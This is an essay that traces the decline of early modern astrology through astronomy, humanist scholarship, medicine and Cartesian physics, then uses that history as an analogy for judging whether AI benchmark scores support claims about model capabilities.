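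### What a horoscope needs from astronomy

An astrological chart uses only the planets' apparent positions, so moving the sun to the centre of the universe does not change it. In a simplified example, suppose that the earth is 1 unit from the sun, Mars is 1.5 units from the sun, and Mars is 90 degrees ahead of the earth as seen from the sun. With the sun at the centre of a grid, the earth is at (1, 0) and Mars is at (0, 1.5). The astrologer finds the direction of Mars from the earth by subtracting the earth's position from that of Mars, which gives (−1, 1.5), or about 124 degrees, in the sign of Leo. The sun lies in the direction (−1, 0), or 180 degrees, at the start of Libra. The two are 56 degrees apart, close to the 60-degree angle that astrologers consider friendly.

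Tycho Brahe preferred a system in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles a stationary earth. With the earth now at the centre of the grid, the sun is at (−1, 0). Mars is 1.5 units from the sun in the same direction as before, at (−1, 1.5). Mars is still in Leo, 56 degrees from the sun, so the astrologer's rules give the same verdict.

Astrologers had a practical reason to welcome the new astronomy, since it gave them better tables. At Wittenberg, Erasmus Reinhold and his students used Copernicus's methods of calculation but ignored his new arrangement of the planets. In seventeenth-century England, the astrologers Vincent Wing and Thomas Streete credited the accuracy of their work to Kepler's tables of 1627. Newton first learned about Copernicus's system and Kepler's elliptical orbits from Wing and Streete.

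Some of the earliest supporters of Copernicus were astrologers. Copernicus's pupil Georg Joachim Rheticus published the first account of the theory in 1540, and in it he tied the rise and fall of empires to a slow change in the earth's orbit. *Kepler’s Early Career in Astrology, 1594–1599* (Boner, 2013) describes Kepler's first post, at the Protestant seminary in Graz, where he had to teach mathematics and publish astrological calendars. Kepler was already a Copernican by then. Galileo also cast horoscopes, including some for his own daughters.

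The historian Robert Westman went further in *The Copernican Question* (2011), arguing that Copernicus rearranged the planets to protect astrology. The Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola had complained in a book printed in 1496 that astrologers disagreed about the order of the planets. Copernicus was a student in Bologna around that time and lived with Domenico Maria di Novara, an astronomer who issued astrological forecasts. In Westman's view, Copernicus read Pico's attack and set out to repair the astronomy that astrology depended on.

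This would make the theory that supposedly destroyed astrology an attempt to save it. But the evidence is circumstantial. Westman has no passage in which Copernicus states this motive, and Copernicus's major book never discusses astrology. That omission is not conclusive, because the Regiomontanus textbook he used as a model doesn't discuss it either. Pfeffer reports that other scholars have heavily criticised Westman's claims about Copernicus and astrology, and she singles out critiques by Noel Swerdlow and Michael Shank. Westman published a defence in 2013. Even if his critics are right about Copernicus's motives, a sun-centred system did not undermine horoscopes.

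The new star and the comet undermined Aristotle's cosmology more than they undermined astrology. They showed that the heavens change, but a changing body can still act on the earth, as the sun does despite its spots. Astrologers could also interpret such events as new signs. Still, according to Gábor Almási's research, as Pfeffer describes it, many writers in the debate that followed rejected astrology on philosophical and scientific grounds, appealing to reason and experience. The discoveries seem to have given critics an occasion to argue against astrology without supplying a decisive argument.

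Geography was a more direct problem for astrology. Astrologers traditionally connected the signs of the zodiac with the seasons, which are reversed south of the equator. The sun is in Leo during the hottest weeks in Alexandria, where Ptolemy wrote, but those weeks fall in the Peruvian winter. The southern sky also has constellations that European tables left out, as the Peruvian astronomer Antonio de la Calancha noted. In the early seventeenth century, astrologers tried to work out new rules for New Spain but struggled to agree. An astrologer in Mexico City could still sell almanacs while the theory remained unsettled. Pfeffer judges that the Americas posed a serious challenge to astrological theory but less of one to its practice.

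Gravitation is the best candidate for a theory that directly contradicts astrology, at least for the planets. Newton used it to explain the tides, which Ptolemy had offered as evidence of celestial influence. A body's power to raise tides depends on its mass divided by the cube of its distance. By modern figures, even at their closest, Venus raises a tide less than one ten-thousandth as high as the moon's, and Mars one about three millionths as high. The angle between the sun and moon does affect the tides, but not in the way astrologers' rules would suggest. Astrologers called both 90 and 180 degrees hostile, whereas tides are weakest at 90 degrees and strongest when the sun and moon are together or opposite.

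Newton's theory of gravitation still allowed for some lunar influence, however, and Newtonian physicians such as Richard Mead used it to explain how the sun and moon might affect the human body. The theory also came too late to start astrology's decline, since Dutch academics had already been ignoring astrology for decades when Newton published it in 1687.

### Rereading Aristotle and Galen

Humanists trying to understand Aristotle better were the first to damage astrology's explanation. They studied ancient texts in the original languages and suspected that medieval and Arabic commentators had added their own doctrines to his. One of them, Pico, argued in his 1496 book that Aristotle's *Meteorology* contained no hidden celestial influences. Aristotle held that the heavens acted on the earth only through light, heat and motion, and Pico thought that everything except the sun and moon was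 too far away to affect life on earth.

A birth chart is hard to fit into these limits. The first six houses, including the one for the body and life, lie below the horizon, so a planet in one of them sends no light to the birthplace. The sun's heat might explain the seasons, but it can't explain why the seventh house should govern marriage.

Universities went on teaching astrology for more than a century after Pico's book against it, and several of the best astronomers of that century tried to reform it. Older historians nevertheless sometimes credited Pico with suddenly destroying astrology. A recent book on the history of cosmography similarly claims that a wave of rationalism beginning with Pico swept astrology out of the universities. *From the Halls of the Academy to the Streets and Coffee Shops* calls that argument reductive, and the chronology supports the objection.

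Pico's influence was slower and more specific. Pfeffer cites Craig Martin's study of early seventeenth-century Italian commentaries on the *Meteorology*. The commentators followed Pico in holding that celestial influences beyond light and motion had no place in Aristotle. They also rejected explaining the history of religions by the stars, which the Church considered impious. They objected to astrology, though, because it was incompatible with Aristotle. Many philosophers outside Italy still read the *Meteorology* as support for astrology, but the Italian commentaries influenced generations of students.

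Medicine went through a similar change. The French physician Jean Fernel had used a theory of celestial heat to join astrology and Christianity with the ideas of Plato, Aristotle and Galen, the Greek physician whose works dominated medical teaching. He relied partly on *De mundo* (On the Universe), which scholars had attributed to Aristotle. By the 1550s they had decided that Aristotle did not write it.

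Galen's reputation as an astrologer rested mainly on two works. One linked the turning points of fevers, known as critical days, to the phases of the moon. The other, *De decubitu*, taught physicians to predict the course of an illness from the sky at the moment the patient took to bed. As Greek manuscripts of Galen spread through northern Italy in the late fifteenth century, scholars could compare his works directly. They found that he had some interest in astrology but little technical skill, and that most of his medicine did not depend on it. In the mid-sixteenth century, scholars concluded that he had not written *De decubitu*.

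A physician could still cast a chart for the moment a patient took to bed, and its predictions were no more or less accurate than before, but he could no longer justify the practice by saying that Galen had done the same. Many learned physicians reinterpreted the critical days as a matter of astronomy, and some medical professors argued that when Hippocrates blamed the heavens for an illness, he meant the surrounding air.

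Physicians also had practical reasons for losing interest. A conjunction of Saturn and Jupiter might be the remote cause of a plague, but they could do nothing about it. Pfeffer describes doctors, including some keen supporters of astrology, concentrating increasingly on proximate causes, the ones nearest to the patient's illness. Medicine also had a real rival theory at the time, the chemical medicine of Paracelsus and his followers. They challenged Galen directly, but they too assumed some connection between the heavens and the earth, and historians have not yet worked out whether their theory hurt astrology.

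The classical scholar Joseph Scaliger attacked the distinguished history that astrology's defenders had claimed for it. *A falling star*, a 2026 conference paper, recounts Tycho Brahe's version, in which Adam invented the science of the stars and it passed to Abraham, then to the Egyptians and Greeks, and eventually to Copernicus. Scaliger replaced this kind of story with one in which astrology began as pagan superstition. By the late seventeenth century, the French Protestant writer Pierre Bayle could claim that the first ancient stargazers had been true scientists, and that greedy men had later twisted their observations into astrology to exploit the superstitious.

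Although an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true (alchemists discovered plenty of sound chemistry), Christian astrologers had used astrology's origin as evidence for it. If God had taught astrology to Adam, a modern failure could only mean that people had forgotten part of it, and a reformer could hope to recover that part. Anyone who accepted Scaliger's history had no perfect ancient astrology to restore. Pfeffer found such histories throughout seventeenth-century attacks on astrology, and even Sigüenza, the professor in Mexico City who gave up on his own almanac forecasts, used them.

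None of these scholars needed a rival theory of nature. Astrology was already losing its place in natural philosophy before Aristotle's ideas were displaced. The Italian commentators were Aristotelians, and the physicians who discarded *De decubitu* were trying to be better followers of Galen.

### Descartes and the Cartesian astrologers

René Descartes offered a complete replacement for Aristotle's physics. In his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), matter fills all space, and all physical change comes from particles of matter pushing on each other. A vortex, or whirlpool of fine matter, surrounds each star and carries its planets around it, and light is pressure travelling through this matter. Descartes rejected occult qualities, the hidden powers that university philosophers had used to explain magnets, tides and the influence of the planets.

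Descartes' physics was flexible enough to allow Jupiter to favour a newborn child. A stream of particles would have to carry the effect from the planet to Earth, and Descartes described no such stream. But he explained magnets by tiny screw-shaped particles that pass through matching pores in iron, and someone could have invented particles for Jupiter in the same way.

In a short treatise of 1671, Claude Gadroys, a French follower of Descartes, gave a mechanical explanation of celestial influence that was consistent with Cartesian physics, according to *Cartesian Anti-Astrology* (2020). He also exposed a contradiction in the theory of vortices, which seemed to rule out any such influence even though light from the stars must reach the earth for people to see them.

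Peter Megerlin, a professor of mathematics at Basel, wrote a Cartesian astrology around 1680 that remained in manuscript. He also published a defence of Copernicus. He accepted Cartesianism, Copernicanism and astrology together, which suggests that neither theory made astrology untenable.

Gadroys and Megerlin show that a competent Cartesian could believe in astrology, but not that many did. *Cartesian Anti-Astrology* describes Descartes's early followers as widely known for their hostility to astrology, and calls the reason unclear, given how much their physics allowed. A mechanical account of celestial influence would also have left most of the astrologer's work unexplained. Streams of particles might make it plausible that Mars affects people on earth, but they would not explain why it should rule Aries.

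Hostility to astrology that did not follow from the physics probably had an earlier source. *The marginalization of astrology among Dutch astronomers* (Vermij, 2014) found that astronomers in the Dutch Republic abandoned astrology rapidly in the first half of the seventeenth century, and that no trace of it was left in Dutch academic writing by the second half. Belief in celestial influence lasted much longer, and even convinced opponents of Aristotle tried to explain the effects of planetary oppositions and conjunctions. Scepticism about predictions was already widespread when Descartes first expressed it in a philosophy that denied celestial influence.

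These astronomers gave up astrology while educated people still accepted the explanation for it, so the older account has the order of events backwards, at least in their case. Vermij suggests that Descartes may have become popular partly because people had already rejected astrology and welcomed a philosophy without occult causes. *From the Halls of the Academy to the Streets and Coffee Shops* similarly proposes that in England and France, the association of judicial astrology with riot and unrest helped make a mechanical universe attractive.

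The order of events is good evidence that Descartes did not begin the decline in the Netherlands. Vermij's suggestion about why people welcomed him is harder to prove. Cartesian physics had other attractions, such as its account of almost everything by a few simple principles, and a reader might have adopted it without having thought about astrology for years. Letters showing that individual scholars abandoned astrology and then praised Descartes for doing without it would be stronger evidence. His physics could still have made the change permanent, since textbooks such as Jacques Rohault's taught it to students and attacked astrology.

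### Astronomers with other things to do

The Dutch astronomers stopped paying attention to astrology without refuting it. Vermij found that leading humanist scholars in the country knew Pico's arguments and referred to them, but the astronomers had become absorbed in how the universe is constructed. Heliocentrism did matter here, because it gave them something better to work on. Pfeffer calls it a distraction for astrology and thinks this part of Westman's book agrees with what other historians are finding.

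An astronomer in 1620 had many questions to draw him away from astrology. He could try to decide between Copernicus's system and Tycho's, study the nature of comets, or ask whether other worlds had inhabitants. He could make progress on at least some of these, because a better telescope or a longer series of measurements could settle a point. Kuhn's remark that astrology had no puzzles helps explain why able people would prefer this work, even if they still believed in the influence of the planets.

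Mathematicians also had other ways to earn money. Pfeffer draws on an article by Mario Biagioli, who found that changes in warfare and water management between 1450 and 1600 created new jobs for Italian mathematicians. Some of this work had once been low in status but became respectable and lucrative, so a mathematician who needed an income had less reason to sell horoscopes. Reputation mattered too. Almási connects Tycho's retreat from astrology in his public writings with his wish to be known as an observer of the heavens.

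Neglect of this kind is hard to document because people seldom write about what they have stopped thinking about. Keith Thomas, whose *Religion and the Decline of Magic* (1971) shaped later work on the subject, called the decline of astrology a silent revolution because he found so few direct scientific attacks on it. John Flamsteed, England's first Astronomer Royal, wrote such an attack but never published it. In 1675 he drew up a horoscope for the founding of the Greenwich observatory and wrote on it, in Latin, a line from Horace that asks friends whether they can keep from laughing.

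Silence in print can have other causes. Some of the Dutch astronomers continued to practise astrology in private, and Catholic authors had to consider censors. Pfeffer also warns against concluding from the silence that arguments did not matter. The humanist rereadings and the problem of the southern sky were new, and an old argument can become persuasive when circumstances change.

The evidence favours different explanations for different groups. Distraction fits the astronomers best, because they dropped astrology early and without much argument. Natural philosophers and physicians lost their reasons for thinking astrology should work, mostly by studying their own authorities more closely. The idea that a new theory of the universe contradicted the horoscope has the least support, because the main candidate theories either did not affect the horoscope or arrived after the decline had begun.

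Distraction cannot fully explain astrology's decline, even among astronomers, because specialists come back to many subjects after neglecting them for a generation. By 1700, an astronomer who wanted to return to astrology would have found little in the new physics to explain it, and colleagues would have considered it a superstition. The loss of a physical explanation may have mattered most by preventing a revival.

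### Thagard's criterion

Philosophers have asked whether a practice can become a pseudoscience because something better comes along. Thagard (1978), in *Why Astrology is a Pseudoscience*, proposed a criterion that depends on social and historical facts as well as on logic. Monton, in *Pseudoscience*, quotes it in full. A theory is pseudoscientific if and only if it meets both of these conditions:

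- It has made less progress than alternative theories over a long period, and it faces many unsolved problems.
- Its practitioners make little attempt to solve the problems, show no concern for comparing the theory with others, and are selective about which confirmations and disconfirmations they consider.

On this definition, a theory can be scientific in one century and pseudoscientific in another even if the theory itself stays the same. Beko explains how Thagard applies the definition to modern astrology. Astrologers have not solved some problems, such as how to account for the planets discovered since antiquity, and psychology is a more progressive theory of personality and behaviour. Thagard later added that pseudosciences tend to reason from resemblances where a science would look for statistical correlations. For instance, astrologers connected Mars with blood and war because it looks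 red.

The criterion is hard to apply to the seventeenth century because astrology had few strong rivals then. Wilhelm Wundt opened what is usually called the first psychology laboratory in 1879, well over a century after universities had given up astrology. Astrological weather forecasting had no strong rival either, since regular public forecasts in Britain began only in 1861. Public health fits the criterion better, because by the eighteenth century political economy and the study of population had begun to outperform anything astrologers could offer.

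Astrology in 1650 does not clearly satisfy the second condition. Its practitioners were selective about their successes, but Kepler and Morin had tried to reform it, and Goad soon would. Thagard himself opposed calling the astrology of antiquity or the Renaissance pseudoscientific.

By Thagard's criterion, then, astrology was not yet a pseudoscience when the Dutch astronomers abandoned it. This is no objection to the criterion as a definition, since Thagard was classifying disciplines rather than explaining why people leave them. But it does count against the popular idea that scholars replaced astrology with a better method of prediction. They had no better way to predict marriages, careers or next year's harvest, and mostly stopped expecting the heavens to answer such questions. Thomas noticed the same thing about magic in general, which people abandoned before they had effective techniques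 to replace it.

Monton objects that a theory should not need a rival to count as pseudoscience. Thagard had conceded that he could not apply the label to biorhythms, a fad for predicting people's good and bad days from their date of birth, because nobody had a more detailed alternative theory. Monton thinks the evidence against biorhythms, and the way their promoters treated it, are enough to justify the label. Neumann's comparison of the Breslau death registers with the moon supports Monton's view, since it counted against a doctrine without offering another way to predict deaths.

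Monton also imagines a theory whose practitioners are hard-working, except for a lazy tenth who ignore criticism. A villain murders all the hard-working ones at a conference. By Thagard's definition, the murders would turn the theory into a pseudoscience, which Monton finds implausible.

Something like this happened to astrology, though nobody intended it. Once the universities stopped teaching it, the trained astrologers gradually died out, and people without a university education produced more and more of the almanacs. Few of the remaining astrologers had the mathematical training or the time to continue what Kepler and Goad had attempted. Exclusion from the universities may partly explain later astrologers' lack of interest in testing their art, which Thagard treats as part of what makes astrology a pseudoscience.

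## What could support capability claims better than scores alone

Astrologers used Aristotle's physics to explain why their art should work, but AI evaluators have never had a comparable theory connecting a benchmark score to an ability. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers mostly treat the score and the ability as the same thing. If a model does well on a mathematics benchmark, they report that it can reason mathematically.

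Evaluators could use random sampling to justify drawing capability claims from scores. A factory that tests 200 bolts drawn at random from a batch can estimate how many of the rest will hold, even without a theory of why bolts fail. Similarly, if a benchmark's tasks were a random sample of the work a model will do, evaluators could use its scores to forecast how well the model will do that work. Without such a sample, they have to argue that the scores reflect an underlying ability that the model will also use elsewhere, and they need evidence that this ability exists and that the benchmark measures it.

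Benchmarks work best when the test closely resembles the intended use. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, mention the work on protein structures that earned John Jumper and Demis Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. Their system had succeeded in a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and biologists wanted to use it for much the same task.

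### The evidence in 445 benchmark papers

Bean and colleagues examined how the makers of language-model benchmarks justify their claims. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An AI model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts kept 445. The experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it was scored and what evidence supported it. When two experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between the review's percentages mean little.

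Few of these benchmarks can rely on the argument from sampling. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and only 17.1 per cent chose any of their tasks at random. More than a quarter used data that was easy to get. Most papers defined the ability they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others could not easily tell a real lead from luck.

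The reviewers' figure of 53.4 per cent for evidence of construct validity is fairly generous, because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2 per cent compared their results with a more realistic setting.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including that benchmark makers define the ability they are testing precisely, say what they have left out, and separate the ability from other skills the test requires. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, so a model may solve the problem but fail because of how it formats the answer. Testing the format separately, or allowing another attempt, would show which skill was missing.

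They also want tasks that represent the whole range of the ability. Some evaluators use questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score there does not show that a model can handle awkward numbers. Testing the whole range is good advice and would make many claims easier to check, but it would not establish that a general mathematical ability explains the scores.

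### Inferring an ability from correlations

Psychologists have worked on the same problem for more than a century, because nobody can observe intelligence or openness to experience directly. They infer such traits from the way people's scores on different tests vary together. Their simplest tool is the latent-factor model, in which each score has two parts:

score = loading × hidden ability + error

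Scores and abilities are measured in standard deviations from the average. The loading is how strongly a test's score depends on the ability. The error is everything else that affects the score, such as confusing wording or luck.

Suppose three mathematics tests, A, B and C, have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and a model's ability is 1.5 standard deviations above average. The model's expected score on test B is 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2. If it scores 1.0, the error is −0.2. A researcher sees only the score of 1.0 and has to estimate the ability and the loadings from many models' results.

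This is possible because, if the tests share nothing except the ability, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings:

| Pair of tests | Correlation across models |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| A and C | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| B and C | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |

A researcher who knows only the three correlations can calculate 0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48 = 0.81. This is the square of A's loading, so the loading is 0.9, and the hidden ability accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in scores on A. The same calculation gives 36 per cent for C, so C is a much poorer measure of whatever the tests share.

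However, the calculation cannot show what the measures have in common. Two astrologers who had learned from the same handbook would often have agreed about a chart because of what the handbook taught. Similarly, the hidden quantity behind three mathematics benchmarks could be mathematical ability, general ability, model size or practice on tests of that kind.

Psychologists therefore check whether scores on tests of the same ability correlate strongly with each other (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If models' scores on one mathematics test correlated as strongly with their history scores as with their scores on other mathematics tests, there would be no grounds for treating mathematics as a separate ability.

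### Separating ability from size

The hidden factor may reflect a model's size rather than its ability. As developers increase a model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), training data and computing power together, its errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve. These patterns are called scaling laws. They have no counterpart in tests of people, so researchers who borrow a method from psychology can easily mistake size for ability.

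Kearns looked for this mistake in the scores of 4,395 publicly available models on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In an ordinary latent-factor model, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation shared across the puzzle sets. Parameter counts explained nearly half of the variation between models on that factor (R² = 0.474).

Kearns then built a model in which size influences ability, and ability raises scores along an S-shaped curve, because no score can exceed 100 per cent and guessing sets a lower limit. Instead of one dominant factor, this model had two large ones, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variation, and a smaller one accounting for 14 per cent.

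Kearns concludes that this removed a factor that had been standing in for size. The results support a weaker conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but no term for size split the variation almost identically, into 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the curve seems to account for most of the change. The three new factors also still increased with size.

In a second experiment, Kearns set aside one set of puzzles at a time, used the weaker 80 per cent of models to learn how scores on that set related to other results, and then predicted the scores of the strongest 20 per cent. The new method had an average squared error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an earlier method that does not account for measurement error. That difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 per cent of it comes from a single set of puzzles. But predictions from size alone were worse than the new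 method's on all 19 sets, with an average error of 3.561. Other test results evidently contain information about a model that its size does not, which gives some support to the idea of hidden abilities.

### Benchmarks that share a label

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked whether those abilities match the names on the benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They excluded four benchmarks that hardly distinguished between models and four with formatting problems, leaving 48.

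Two reasoning benchmarks often ranked the models no more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did, although they should have if the labels were accurate. The researchers also tried to predict individual answers, assuming either one shared ability for a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, assuming separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Such scores are therefore little evidence for a developer's claim that its model is especially good at reasoning, as opposed to knowing a lot.

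This doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same. Desai and colleagues did not first remove the effect of general ability, and that effect could hide smaller differences. In the same way, a few pupils who come top in everything can hide that others are better at languages than at science. The method can also find a real distinction, since it clearly separated benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests from benchmarks that test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones.

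Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models differently. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because each concept may cover several things, but a buyer can't assume that a model that scores well on one bias test will score well on another.

The way a benchmark is marked also affected the rankings. Sharing an answer format and marking method predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). A benchmark's label can also be misleading, as with BBQ, which is meant to measure social bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reads carelessly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated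 more strongly with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models, so a developer may seem to have reduced bias when it has only improved the model's reading.

### Zhu's two tests

Employers care most about benchmarks meant to stand in for paid work. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether these "economic" benchmarks measure anything that a general score does not. The data are a snapshot of Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard from 6 July 2026, covering 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, so one model can appear several times. The four economic benchmarks cover professional assignments, command-line work, banking procedures and the use of software tools. The main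 tests use only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Zhu set four hypotheses, each with a pass threshold, before collecting the data. The computer's file records date the plan 59 minutes before the data, though Zhu did not deposit the plan publicly until later. Two of the hypotheses failed, and the paper reports them as failures.

Zhu first looked for separate factors in the scores on twelve benchmarks. The scores all rose and fell together, and a standard comparison with random data found only one factor large enough to keep. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the largest accounted for 74.5 per cent of the shared variation. It also tracked the models' release dates, with an R² of 0.505.

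A shared trend of this kind can produce correlations between unrelated things. Among schoolchildren, shoe size rises with reading ability because both increase with age, and the correlation largely disappears among children of the same age. Zhu therefore removed the straight-line effect of release date from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The largest factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6 per cent. The pass mark was a fall of 15 points, so Zhu counted this as a failure. The uncertainty ranged from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the exact figure hardly matters.

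Even after this correction, the rule Zhu had set supported only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. They did group together when Zhu extracted three factors. Correcting for release date is also crude, because newer models really are better and the correction removes some of that progress. The correction is most useful for comparing models of about the same age, which is the choice most buyers face.

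The second test was about prediction. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from different kinds of information:

| Information used | Variation in economic scores explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 46% |
| Average score on the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven benchmarks | 81% |

The three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.019 to 0.055. Zhu had scaled the scores so that their total variation is 1, so the factors explained nearly four percentage points more of the variation and removed about a sixth of the error left by the average. They improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks by a similar amount. The twelve benchmarks together therefore seem to contain information that an average misses, but this isn't specific to the economic ones.

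The two tests are compatible. A school might find no convincing evidence in a class of thirty that arts and science are separate talents, yet still predict the next physics mark slightly better by looking at science marks separately. With 96 configurations, it is difficult to distinguish a new factor clearly from chance, but a small amount of extra detail can still improve a prediction.

The improvement in prediction is less secure than its narrow interval suggests. It appeared with linear methods, which add up weighted scores. With two tree-based methods, which divide models into groups according to whether each score is above or below a threshold, the three factors increased the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu prefers the linear methods because they made smaller errors, and tree-based methods often do badly with so few examples. That preference is reasonable, but the plan did not specify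 which method would decide the question.

Some of the predictions were also easier than they sound. When Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, the eleven predictors still included a harder benchmark from the same family. Factors can give extra weight to a closely related benchmark, which a plain average cannot do, and this may explain part of the gain. Hiding all the economic benchmarks and those closely related to them together would be a better test.

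More importantly, Zhu was predicting one benchmark from others. Almanac-makers worked from similar tables and rules, so one's forecasts might have been a good guide to another's even if both were wrong about the rain. Zhu acknowledges that the study leaves open whether scores predict professional work. To find out, researchers would need results from real jobs for the same models. METR has some, from maintainers' decisions on patches, but they cover only five models, far too few for this kind of analysis.

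### Hardt's science of rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, has spent years studying why benchmarks work at all. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". An October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, presents him as thinking that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

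Hardt explains the phrase in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that shares its title with his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). Researchers put test questions on the internet and competed over the same ones for years. According to statistical theory, they should have locked the questions away, and failing to do so should have made the results worthless. Yet ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, guided real improvements for nearly a decade.

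Hardt argues that the ranking of the models held up even though their scores did not. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* recounts that when researchers later built a new test set for ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Other researchers assembled a deliberately different collection of images called ImageNot, trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and got the same ranking. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. If he is right, a claim that one model is better than another is much safer than a claim that it can do 80 per cent of some kind of work.

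Language models have made even rankings less reliable, partly because developers train them on different and often secret data. One model may have been trained far more than another on the kind of task in a test. This distorts comparisons, though Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt distinguish it from contamination and do not regard it as misconduct (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2024).

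One remedy is to give every model the same extra training before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) did this with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. Without the extra training, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.52. Ignoring ties, this means they agreed about which of two models was better in 76 per cent of cases. With the training, tau rose to 0.76, or agreement in 88 per cent of cases. The share of variation in scores explained by one underlying component rose from 70 to 86 per cent.

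Much of the apparent difference in the models' abilities therefore probably came from differences in their preparation, which may also explain some of the extra detail that helped Zhu's predictions. However, Zhang and colleagues studied fairly small models, with no more than 14 billion parameters. Their method also measures a model's potential after training, so it is less useful to a customer who will use a commercial model as sold.

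Combining many benchmarks into one ranking causes another difficulty, which Hardt compares to the problems of voting systems. Suppose a leaderboard gives a model one point for every rival it beats on each benchmark. Model A beats model B on two benchmarks and loses on a third, so A leads by two points to one. The leaderboard then adds two weak models that lose to both A and B on the first two benchmarks but rank between them on the third. A now has six points and B has seven, so B leads even though neither A nor B has changed.

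The hardest problem is marking models that are better than the people who mark them. Other models can act as judges, but they tend to favour their own answers. Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would. Benchmarks that add harder questions as models improve may not solve the problem either. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof by Hardt's group that progress on these benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

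Hardt's programme gives researchers puzzles they can solve, which Kuhn found missing in astrology. When two benchmarks ranked models differently, Zhang and colleagues could test whether unequal practice was the cause by equalising it and seeing whether the disagreement shrank. But the programme's successes so far have mostly been in ranking models, and they do little to establish how much of a job any model can do.

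Koyejo compares these two uses of a benchmark to a compass and a certificate. A developer can use a rough score as a compass, since a mistake usually only wastes some training. Someone deciding whether a system is ready for use needs a certificate, because mistakes in that decision often harm other people. Certificates exist in narrow fields such as aviation and medical devices, but Koyejo thinks nobody yet knows how to build a general one for open-ended AI systems.

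### Possible rivals to benchmarks

None of the alternatives yet rivals benchmarking in the way a new physics might have rivalled astrology, by contradicting its results, removing its explanation or drawing away its specialists. Latent-factor models come closest to removing an explanation. They are built from benchmark scores, so they cannot replace benchmarks, but they can show that a label such as "reasoning" or "bias" has little support, much as humanists showed that Galen's reputation as an astrologer had little support.

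Measuring work directly can contradict claims based on scores, as METR's studies of patches and programmers' time have done. It is much closer to the factory's test of its bolts, because evaluators observe the work they want to forecast without having to identify a hidden ability. For a company with one important job to hand over to an AI system, a well-designed trial on that job is better evidence than any benchmark.

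But trials are slow and expensive, and their results apply narrowly. Maintainers' opinions of patches for three Python projects are little help in judging how well a model does accounting, and developers may release several new models before a trial ends. A company choosing among thirty models will still need benchmarks to draw up a shortlist. Researchers also have a professional reason to keep using benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that a new machine learning method earns acceptance largely by beating the best existing score. Direct measurement is therefore more likely to correct benchmarks than to replace them, for example by showing how often people at work usually accept the output of models with a given score.

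A theory of how models generalise would be a stronger alternative to scores alone. It would explain which skills a model carries over from its training to unfamiliar tasks, and where those skills fail. Scaling laws are a start, but they are best at predicting a model's error in guessing the next word. Zhang and colleagues found a promising connection between that error and other abilities. They ranked models by how well they predicted text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, this ranking agreed closely with the rankings on the 24 benchmarks after equal practice (an average tau of 0.78). The connection did not hold for models trained to follow instructions, which most people use.

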